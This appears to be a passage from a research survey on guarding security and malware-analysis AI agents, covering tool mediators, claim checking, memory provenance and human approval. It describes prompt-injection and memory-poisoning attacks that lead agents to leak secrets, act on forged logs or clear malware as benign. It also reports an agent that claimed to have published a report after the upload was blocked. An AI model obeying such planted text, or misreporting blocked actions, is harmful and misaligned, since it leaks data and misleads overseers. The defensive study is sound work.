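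The agent's own account is a poor substitute for these logs. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that could upload a status report only through a mediator. In four runs the mediator blocked the upload, and each time the agent claimed to have published the report.

### What the RARE-Guard tests showed

In the controlled holdout, 15 unsafe proposals remained after the software marked the sample's text as data, and the mediator denied all of them. It allowed the request in all 40 cases where the matching instruction came from the analyst instead, so it was not denying every request.

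These results are good, but they don't predict how often the mediator would stop an unfamiliar attack. Fixed code gives the same answer every time, so the test mainly shows that the rules covered the actions Santos-Grueiro had planted. The mediator would stop a different unsafe action only if a rule covered that action too.

The mediator allowed the analyst's request in all 40 cases that included one, but only 8 of those cases met the criterion for completing the task. Refusals therefore did not cause the 32 failures. Santos-Grueiro concludes that correct authorisation does not imply successful analysis.

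The same thing happened in the study with real output from Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. In all 32 sessions where the analyst requested the action, the model proposed it, the mediator allowed it and the software ran it. Only six of those sessions ended with a correct report, compared with 31 of 32 on clean programs. The reason for this gap is unclear.

That study did not test whether the mediator blocks unsafe actions, because neither model proposed the unsafe action in its 32 adversarial sessions. The evidence that RARE-Guard's mediator stops attacks therefore comes from 15 proposals by two models in one synthetic test.

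### Other designs

Four other designs put fixed code between an agent and its tools. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) describes Agent-Lock, which controls agents that respond to security incidents. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing permissions and a mediator that enforces them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes out-of-band policy enforcement, which controls both an agent's requests and the data it gets back. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes software that runs coding agents and checks permissions before every action.

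| Design | What its rules can consider | What its developers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Lock | Importance of the target, planned maintenance, trust in the evidence, number of recent actions | 50 synthetic security incidents, some with injected text |
| Agenra | Number of earlier uses, origin of each argument, approval of the exact call | Changes to policies, and agents under attack |
| Out-of-band policy enforcement | Limits set by the data's owner, narrower limits for each agent, content of the reply | 3,621 trials on imitation business systems |
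| Metis | Session mode, permission rules, file locations | Ten permission decisions, with no injection attacks |

Agent-Lock is the only one of the four built for security operations, and none of them has published results on malware analysis.

### Rules that depend on the target

A SOC agent may be able to shut down machines and disable accounts, and whether such a request is safe often depends on information that isn't in the request. For example, isolating one office laptop is routine, but isolating a domain controller, the server that handles logins on a Windows network, could stop a whole company from working.

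Agent-Lock looks up each target in the organisation's inventory, which ranks machines by importance. It blocks any request to isolate or shut down a machine in the top rank, and it treats a machine missing from the inventory as top-ranked. For some other actions, it also checks whether the evidence behind the request comes from a source the organisation trusts. Text that a visitor's browser supplies in a web request, for example, counts as low-trust. Agent-Lock then allows the request, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

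Letting fixed code decide which tool calls may run reduces the danger of false alarms. A forged log entry might convince the agent that a domain controller is infected, but the agent still couldn't disconnect it. Addington proves this for a single manipulated log entry. The proof is simple because the rule for top-ranked machines doesn't use the log, but it assumes that the inventory ranks those machines correctly.

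Addington compared Agent-Lock with an unprotected GPT-4 agent and with a version that checked only the format of each request. Each of the 50 incidents ran five times:

| Outcome | No protection | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong action on a harmless anomaly | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or wrong action on injected or forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

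The format check made little difference because a well-formed request can still be what the attacker wanted. Agent-Lock removed all the observed violations but wrongly rejected 6% of valid actions. In a real incident, such a rejection could delay the response to an intruder.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. In a separate test on the ten incidents with injected text, eight attacks succeeded when Addington switched off the check on the evidence's source, and none did with it on. Eight successes would be more than half of the 15 incidents in the table's last row, yet the unprotected agent failed in only 22% of them, a difference Addington does not explain. The incidents were also synthetic, built from a public dataset of network traffic, and GPT-4 is now very old.

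### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Several requests can each be acceptable but cause damage together. Agent-Lock therefore escalates when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. It is also designed to block a series of actions that would cut the SOC off from its monitoring. Addington's experiments covered only the checks on individual plans, so these rules about sequences remain untested.

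Agenra uses quotas to limit how many times an agent can attempt an action. In its main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice once. Before the mail tool runs, the mediator checks that the text came from the step that removes private fields, that the address matches the one in the designated directory, and that the agent has not already used its quota of one attempt, successful or not.

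The part of Agenra that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The proofs show, for example, that no permission exceeds its quota. They do not cover the tools or the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools.

Quotas can make a policy hard to change safely, because widening one permission can block actions that were previously allowed. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists the permission for B first and the permission for A second, and the mediator always uses the first one that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A a second time, which the original policy did not allow.

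Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for this problem and tested it on 51 policy changes they had written. It certified all 21 changes that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified policy can still be unsafe. For instance, raising Alice's quota to two keeps all the old workflows but also allows a second email.

The researchers also tested an earlier version of the email policy on agents under attack. Without protection, an agent running the open model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks, and one running Hermes sent it in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both counts to zero. A simpler mediator that the researchers wrote by hand did equally well, so the result is evidence for mediation in general but not much evidence for the value of the proofs.

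The attacks still disrupted the agents' work, since blocking a harmful call does not return an agent to its original task. Both models completed all five clean tasks in every set-up, but Qwen completed only five of the 20 attacked tasks and Hermes only ten, with or without a mediator.

In tests on GitHub tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a mediator, so the tests could not show any security benefit from adding one. A team may still want a mediator to protect against attacks that the model does not resist.

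### Checking what the tool returns

A permitted call can return data that the agent should not receive. Millstone and colleagues therefore have their mediator act on both the call and the reply. It can narrow a search before it runs, then remove records or fields from the reply before the model reads it.

The data's owner sets a policy that limits what any agent may do, and a second policy can only narrow those limits for a particular agent. In a SOC, the team responsible for the log store could set limits that the developers of a new agent could not loosen.

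Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system, so they have an interest in the result. They tested a simplified version on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which organisations use to track work and support requests. Four models attempted 71 tasks under several set-ups. Some set-ups included six rules about handling data in the prompt, and others also had the mediator enforce the policy.

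| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

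The rules in the prompt made the answers more discreet, but the model had usually received the protected data by the time it answered, whereas the mediator acted before that point. The researchers' main estimate gives each scenario equal weight, because some had many more trials than others. By that estimate, the mediator reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

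The fall in fulfilled tasks, from 79.1% to 60.9%, is partly deliberate. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy was meant to deny the request or hold it for approval. But the agents' fulfilment rate was also only 71.7% on tasks that the policy allowed after restricting the request or the reply, compared with 90.0% on the five tasks it allowed unchanged. Ordinary work would probably involve fewer restrictions than this test, which concentrated on tasks that the policy was meant to restrict, deny or hold for approval.

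A model can still guess data that has been removed from a reply. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full mediator, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agent had worked it out from information the policy allowed.

Filtering a tool's reply has the same problem for malware analysis as a typed view, because the withheld text may be the evidence. Filtering works better for confidential material. For example, an agent investigating one compromised laptop rarely needs the contents of every employee's mailbox, and withholding them prevents the agent from leaking them.

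### Missing rules

Fixed code can enforce a policy reliably even when the policy is incomplete. Agenra's original email policy required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their trials, the policy allowed five that should have failed, while the hand-written mediator denied all five. They then added the missing rule, which blocked those calls and left every legitimate order of steps working. Agenra's proofs could not have revealed the gap, because the code was enforcing the policy correctly.

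The other designs have the same weakness. Addington acknowledges that a missing rule leaves Agent-Lock vulnerable, and Millstone and colleagues accept that their mediator will enforce an owner's mistaken policy. It is also largely unknown how much effort it takes to write good rules. Addington lists this as future work, and Shivakumar and colleagues have not studied how easily developers can write policies in their language.

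A rule also has to cover every route to the same effect. A coding agent may be able to change a file through its own editing tool, a command shell or an outside program connected through MCP. Metis puts all its registered tools through one permission check, which returns allow, ask or deny. Yu tested one authorised and one unauthorised change on each of five routes, and all ten decisions were correct. Yu did not carry out any of the changes or include any injected text, so the test is evidence that the check covered those routes but does not measure how Metis performs under attack.

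When an agent hands work to another agent, Metis gives the second agent a copy of the permission check and a restricted set of tools. In Yu's test, the second agent could make a forbidden change with both protections removed, but not with both in place. Yu ran only one case of each kind and did not test the protections separately.

Permission checks do not undo mistakes. In one of Yu's fault tests, an action changed some data and then failed, but the change remained. A mediator that allows an agent to alter a firewall therefore needs a separate way to restore the old settings.

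### Harm through a permitted tool

Even a complete list of allowed tools and destinations may not prevent harm, because an agent can misuse a tool it needs for its job. Yu notes that Metis may allow a harmful edit to a file in a location where the agent has permission to work.

Singh and Srinivasa studied this problem with the coding agent's uploads. The agent had to send a status report to an approved server. Injected text contained an instruction to include a secret. A rule that checked only the destination allowed the upload because the server was approved.

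They compared several set-ups on two collections of tasks:

| Set-up | Secrets sent or other harm, first collection | Harmless tasks completed, first collection | Secrets sent or other harm, second collection | Harmless tasks completed, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
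| Sandbox, with approved uploads sent by a mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Cutting off the network stopped every observed attack but also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator restored the uploads but also let some of the leaks happen again. The sandbox was still working, but the mediator sent approved uploads by a separate route that the sandbox did not control.

The obvious remedy is to check the content as well. In a small follow-up, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a few exact versions of a public message. This blocked both attacks but also blocked both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different form. A more flexible rule allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks.

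The study used one local model and hand-written attacks, and the follow-up had only two runs of each kind. The results show that a destination rule can fail in this way, but not how often. The successful content rule was also tested on an easy case, because the designers knew the one message the agent was supposed to send. Designers could not list every legitimate malware report in advance.

An analysis agent that submits files to an outside scanning service would need rules about content for the same reason. Even if the service is an approved destination, a suspicious document can contain a customer's confidential data. It may be simpler to let the agent send a file's hash automatically but require a person to approve sending the file itself.

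### When a person has to approve

Some tool calls are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. Agent-Lock and Metis refer these to a person, and out-of-band policy enforcement can hold them until someone outside the agent decides.

A person may take minutes or hours to approve a request, while Agent-Lock's own checks added an average of 54 milliseconds to each one. Addington argues that if someone has to review every decision, the agent is only making recommendations and has lost its main advantage, speed.

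People also approve requests without understanding them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that few users pay attention to permission screens when installing software, and that users tend to accept dialogs that look familiar. It also cites a 2026 finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them.

Incident reports suggest that human review also fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision. Such prompts typically show a command without its effect on the user's files. (Some reports had both problems.)

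*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. This is useful if the person objected only to the method. If the person objected to the goal, the refusal has to cover the goal too, or the agent may keep pursuing it through calls that the rules allow.

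Fewer and better approval prompts would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to reduce their number, including asking for one decision on a group of related actions or a whole plan. Some systems let an agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would reach outside it. This suits malware analysis well, because an agent can search and decompile a sample without leaving the sandbox.

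Approving a whole plan is riskier for an analysis agent because later steps depend on what it finds in the sample. A person who approves "investigate and contain the threat" has not yet seen the evidence for any particular containment step.

Written rules can replace some approval prompts, but they do not remove the need for judgement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated reviewer whose decisions they can't inspect. They also found that a permission granted in advance may not suit a later situation.

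An approval should cover as little as possible. In Agenra, a reviewer can approve one exact call, which the agent can make once. If the agent changes the text or the recipient afterwards, it needs a new approval. This prevents a harmless-looking request from turning into a different action after approval, but it can't correct a reviewer's bad decision.

The approval prompt should also state what the action would change and whether the team could reverse it. If the agent asks to isolate a machine, the analyst needs to know which services would stop and what evidence supports the request. The prompt should take that evidence from the stored records and show where each record came from, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's claim.

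Teams can test whether their reviewers are checking the agent's requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take to decide and how often they edit or reject a request. It also suggests giving them realistic but incorrect proposals, with software that blocks the action if they approve it. If reviewers regularly approve these proposals, the agent is in practice acting alone, whatever its official settings.

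## Keeping false claims out of the report and the agent's memory

A mediator controls the agent's actions, but an attacker may only need the agent to reach a false conclusion. A false description of a program breaks no tool rules and contains no instruction for the model to reject. To keep false descriptions out of the report, software has to check each of the agent's claims against the evidence for it.

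### A false account of a program's purpose

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on real malware from a public collection. They added text to each program giving a false, innocent account of its purpose. Ordinary software then extracted the file's details, including the added text, and a model used them to classify the file as benign, suspicious or malicious, or declined to decide.

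Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called 35 of 50 Windows samples malicious. Afterwards, it called 30 of those 35 benign. A version of the attack that gave the model direct orders changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

| Model | Called benign after the change | Called anything other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
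| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The last column overstates the effect on GPT and Claude because Choi and colleagues measured every change from Gemini's original verdicts. Before the change, GPT had rated nine of its 25 samples suspicious, and Claude had rated one of its 15 suspicious. The attack therefore lowered at most 16 of GPT's verdicts and 14 of Claude's. These downgrades still matter because analysts often start with the most serious verdicts and may reach a merely suspicious file much later.

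After the change, Gemini classified 16 of 40 Linux malware samples as benign, and the other two models again classified none as benign. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Choi and colleagues then warned Gemini in the prompt that an attacker controlled the text in the file, and told it to verify any description of the program it found there. Benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 of 35. The 29 comes from a fresh run without the warning, so it differs from the earlier 30. The prompt did not mention this particular attack, so the improvement may carry over to similar ones. But 15 wrong verdicts out of 35 is still far too many if nobody checks them.

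The prompt instructed Gemini to verify descriptions but included little to check them against. Ordinary software could do some of the checking first. For example, if text in a file names a software company, a program could look for a valid digital signature from that company and mark the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. Choi and colleagues proposed such checks but did not test them. A missing signature would not prove that a file is malicious, since plenty of legitimate software is unsigned.

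A misleading name can cause the same problem. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes malware containing a function whose name suggested that it worked with a network driver. The function's code wrote a Run key, a Windows setting that starts a program when the user logs in. Microsoft's agent, Project Ire, flagged the name as suspicious and did not report that the malware intercepted network traffic. A less careful agent might have reported this, and defenders might then have written detection rules for behaviour that did not exist. Microsoft chose this case to show its agent working well, so the example does not establish how often agents get this right.

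### Checking a claim against its evidence

Santos-Grueiro's RARE-Guard does not rely on the model to be careful. The model drafts its claims and cites the handles of the records behind each one. Fixed code then decides whether the report may present the claim as confirmed:

1. **Look up the records.** The code finds each cited handle in the table of origins. If a handle does not exist, the claim fails.
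2. **Discard unsuitable records.** The code drops any record that can't support this kind of claim. A claim about what a program did, for example, needs a record of it running.
3. **Count what remains.** If there are too few records for this kind of claim, the code downgrades it.
4. **Group records with a common origin.** The code puts records of the same place in the program, or of the same event, into one group. It does the same with records that the table traces back to a single earlier source.
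5. **Count the groups.** The code applies the same threshold again, then validates the claim or downgrades it.

A downgraded claim usually becomes a hypothesis or is labeled as having insufficient evidence. The records stay available to the analyst.

The harmless program from the earlier example, which contains the name of a password-stealing feature, might also have working code that refers to that name, perhaps only to print it. Ghidra, r2pipe and angr would then each report the string and the code that uses it. The agent claims that the program can steal passwords and cites all three records. In this example, that kind of claim needs at least two pieces of support.

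| Step | What the code finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the records | All three handles exist | Continue |
| Discard unsuitable records | Each record links the string to code that can run | Keep all three |
| Count what remains | Three records | Enough, so a simple count would validate the claim |
| Group by origin | All three come from the same string in the same place | One group |
| Count the groups | One group | Too few, so the claim is not validated |

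If a sandbox had also recorded the program opening the browser's password store, that record would form a second group, and the claim could pass. The record would also be much better evidence than the string.

A perfect version of the second step would have rejected all three records, because code that prints a feature's name does not provide the feature. But it is hard for a fixed program to judge what decompiled code means. Grouping catches some of the resulting mistakes.

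### How well the check worked

Santos-Grueiro applied the simple count and the grouped count to the same drafts, so differences in the model's wording or citations could not affect the comparison.

| Test | False claims validated by the simple count | False claims validated after grouping | Supported claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled holdout | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Combined output of three tools | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

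The reduction in the holdout was 57.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 45 to 70). Santos-Grueiro repeated the check after removing the links between records, so that each record seemed to have its own origin. The grouped count then gave the same answer as the simple count in all 384 cases, which confirms that the reduction came from the origin information.

Catching half of the 32 false claims in the combined-tool test required the rule about earlier sources. For 16 claims, the three records pointed to the same place in the program. For the other 16, the records pointed to different places but derived from one recorded source, and grouping by place alone still validated all of these claims.

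The check can group records only if the software has stored the connection between them, and with real malware some connections will be missing. The malware's author also wrote the whole file, so two strings planted in unrelated places can look like separate sources. For a serious claim, requiring a different kind of evidence, such as observed behaviour, is therefore safer than requiring more records of the same kind.

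Grouping did not reduce false claims that arose without an attack. In the combined-tool test, the check validated the false claim in 6 of 32 drafts about clean programs and in 4 of 32 about the harmless controls, with or without grouping. The check removed one kind of error, but the agent still made many others, and the overall share of holdout cases in which it completed its task and made the correct decision about the claim or action rose only from 40.6% to 47.8%.

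The results are not a reason to avoid using several tools. With all three tools combined, the check validated all 32 supported claims. When the agent had only one tool, the check validated 16 of 16 with Ghidra, 9 of 16 with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr.

ALIBI would be a harder test for this design because it makes malware look harmless. The false claims in the combined-tool test instead gave harmless programs capabilities they did not have. A single record can show that a program sent data, but no single record can show that it never does anything harmful. A team would need its own rule for what evidence a benign verdict requires, and Santos-Grueiro does not report testing one. Until such a rule is tested, it seems wise for the software to treat a benign verdict as unconfirmed if it rests mainly on the file's own text.

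### Why the report has to come from the checked claims

The check does not protect the analyst if the false claim reaches them some other way. In the combined-tool test, the code checked the list of claims in each draft but not the free-text answer, which repeated the false claim in all 32 cases. An analyst who read that answer would have seen the claim stated as fact even though the code had downgraded it.

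RARE-Guard therefore builds the final report with fixed code, using only the checked claims and their status. Santos-Grueiro added this step after the main comparison and confirmed that all 864 reports from the workflow tests matched the check's results. The code can fix a formatting error in the model's output, but it can't restore a claim that the check has downgraded.

Reports built this way will probably be less pleasant to read. A model that rewrote the checked claims into smoother prose could easily present a hypothesis as a fact, and nothing would check its version. A team could keep the agent's original free text separately, marked as unchecked, for analysts who want to see how the agent reasoned.

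RARE-Guard also stores the reason for each decision and the records the model cited. An analyst can use these to challenge a downgrade, because a claim might fail either when the program lacks the claimed capability or when the agent did not cite the best record.

The check also can't restore a finding that the model left out. If injected text causes an agent to omit a network connection, there is no claim to check. Fixed code could list important recorded events in every report, such as each outside address the program contacted, regardless of what the model wrote.

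### Keeping doubts attached to saved notes

A false claim can do more damage in an agent's memory than in a report, because the agent may use it in many later cases. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks on memory, and that agents designed to save and retrieve notes more aggressively were easier to exploit.

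Filters fail partly because a false note does not have to contain an instruction. *Utility Under Attack* instead tested ranking notes from untrusted sources lower in the agent's search. The penalty was 0.245, while a note's similarity to the question could add at most 0.45 to its score. An untrusted note then had almost no chance of outranking a moderately relevant trusted one, even when the untrusted note contained the answer. According to the study, any penalty large enough to stop a capable attacker will also exclude useful notes. The approach is particularly unsuitable for malware analysis, because nearly every note about a sample would get the penalty.

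RARE-Guard lets the agent retrieve untrusted notes, but stores each one with its status, its taint and the handles of its supporting records. The agent can upgrade a retrieved hypothesis to a fact only by citing new evidence and passing the claim check again.

Santos-Grueiro tested this on eight programs with two models, for 16 cases. In eight cases, the model issued a request to save an unconfirmed claim as validated. The claim check rejected all eight requests, and the software saved all 16 notes as tainted hypotheses. When the agent later retrieved the notes without new evidence, neither model issued a request to upgrade one. The safeguard is mainly meant to block such upgrades, so the test can't show whether it works.

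The models made no request even when Santos-Grueiro gave them the notes as plain text without the stored labels. They may treat old notes cautiously by default, or saving and retrieving the notes once may be too short a test. In a long investigation, an agent might summarise its notes many times, and each summary could leave out some of the original doubt.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that condensed what an agent had read into short memories. The models often rewrote a suggestion from an outside web page as if it were one of the user's own habits. The agent later acted on the memory because it seemed to reflect what the user wanted. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, the attacker's action went ahead in 93% of the synthetic cases. A prompt injection filter did not change that rate, probably because a summary can lose the wording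 the filter detects. A filter for unsafe content cut the rate to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions.

Xu and colleagues prevented this by storing each memory's source outside the model. Under their rule, a claim has no more authority than the least trusted source behind it:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its sources

Only a recorded event, such as a confirmation from the user, can raise that level, so writing to memory that the user confirmed something has no effect. In tests with this rule, the agent took no unauthorised high-risk actions and could still carry out actions that users had actually confirmed.

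These results assume that the software labels every source correctly, and they concern actions such as purchases, not false claims in a malware report. They support the general idea behind RARE-Guard's safeguard, which is to store a note's origin where the model can't rewrite it. The safeguard itself still needs to be tested with a model that tries to promote an old guess.

### Scoring the model's claims by rule

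In *MARS*, Choi (2026), the lead author of the ALIBI study, separates a model's claims from the final decision in a different way. Choi compared two methods of classifying 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. In one, the model read the extracted evidence and gave a verdict directly. In the other, the model listed claims about the program, and fixed code turned them into a score.

Each claim has one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 to 5. The code multiplies a weight for the category by a factor for the severity, then adds up the results:

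| Example claim | Category weight | Severity factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious use of system functions, severity 4 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Network address in the file, severity 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sign of harmless software, severity 3 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 2.25 |

For the model GLM-5.2, a score below 3.025 means benign, a score of 6.05 or more means malicious, and anything in between means suspicious. This imaginary program would count as benign. An analyst who rejected the third claim could remove it, which would bring the score to 3.75 and change the rating to suspicious.

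The scoring is easy to inspect, but it made the verdicts less accurate on all six models:

| Model | Accuracy of direct verdicts | Accuracy of scored claims | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

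(Rounding explains the small discrepancies in the last column. An older model that its provider has since withdrawn did better with scored claims.)

The models could have reached their high accuracy without understanding the malware, since a simple classifier that used only five properties, such as file size and processor type, reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on the Windows programs and 88.8% on the Linux ones. The comparison between the two methods is more informative because both used the same evidence.

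Removing certain indicators from the evidence also affected scored claims more than direct verdicts. When Choi did this, the share of malware that raised an alert fell by 29 percentage points with scored claims and 10 with direct verdicts. Adding text that looked like instructions had no clear average effect on either method. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 28 of its 44 alerts when the code scored its claims, while GLM-5.2 lost none of its 64. Choi made these changes to the stored evidence, not to the programs.

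The clearest benefit of scored claims is that a team can recalculate old verdicts. Choi reproduced all 9,456 archived verdicts exactly, including those from two models that are no longer available. The team can also adjust a weight and see which past verdicts would change. Rerunning a model is less predictable because it may produce different claims from the same evidence.

The tested version of MARS did not check claims, so its results do not show that checking them makes an agent less accurate. A second pass could label each claim as supported or unsupported, but the same model assigned those labels and they did not affect the score. If the model repeated an attacker's description as a sign of harmless software, the code would count it like any other claim. RARE-Guard's check addresses that problem, but its tests do not show whether it improves verdicts on real malware. For now, a team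 could use a direct verdict to decide which files to examine first, and require that claims be checked before they go in the report.

### When several models or tools agree

Another way to catch false claims is to have several agents review each other's work. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, published in March 2026, describes a system in which four agents analyse Mac malware, each with a different tool (radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja or IDA Pro). The agents work in sequence, and each receives the earlier findings with instructions to verify or reject them. They then review the claims again in a different order before another agent writes the report.

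The system caught several errors introduced by its tools. In one sample, radare2 replaced a slash in a web address with an underscore, and the agent using Ghidra found the correct version. In another, an agent mistook ordinary text from the Go programming language for the address of a hidden server, and the review rejected the claim. Binary Ninja's decompiler also produced a "download" command that did not exist in the malware.

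These examples are convincing because the tools make different mistakes, so comparing their outputs can expose an error. Comparison would not expose a false claim in a planted string, because all four tools would extract the string correctly and agree about it, as the three tools did in Santos-Grueiro's test. The agents might still reject the claim if one of them examined the code closely.

SentinelOne does not report an error rate or a test against injected text. The agents all ran on Claude models and read each other's conclusions, so they could all miss the same things. The design reasonably treats their findings as one growing chain of evidence instead of independent votes.

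Using models from different companies should help, but less than people might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. Kohli estimated this with a standard formula:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

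Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 99.99%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two models were both wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so agreement between better models is not necessarily stronger evidence that their answer is right.

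Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Each p is the share of false claims that one model accepts, and r is again the correlation between the two models' errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 3.7%.

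The formula explains why a second model from a different family may not help much. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, the rate rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered as well as the correlation, so a more accurate reviewer may be a better choice than one from a different family.

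They also propose a check that takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The software queries each model about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. This could help with malware reports, but it would miss a model that consistently accepts a false story.

None of these studies involved an attacker, and two models' errors may overlap even more when both read the same planted text. Disagreement can still be very useful. Neither GPT nor Claude called any of the ALIBI samples benign, so a team that ran either of them alongside Gemini would have seen a conflict on all 30 files that Gemini wrongly cleared.

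A direct test can show that a claim is false even when every reviewer agrees with it. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used teams of AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library, but another agent compiled and tested the library and found that the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all read the same code and found the same argument persuasive. In a different library, the agents unanimously rejected a flaw that turned out to be real.

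One way to check a report's claim about malware is to run the sample in a sandbox, or emulate the function in question, and see whether it does what the report says. Unlike rereading the text in the file, this can produce evidence that contradicts that text. Observing the claimed behavior is strong evidence for the claim, but failing to observe it is much weaker evidence against it, because malware may behave differently when it detects a sandbox or may wait for a command that never arrives.
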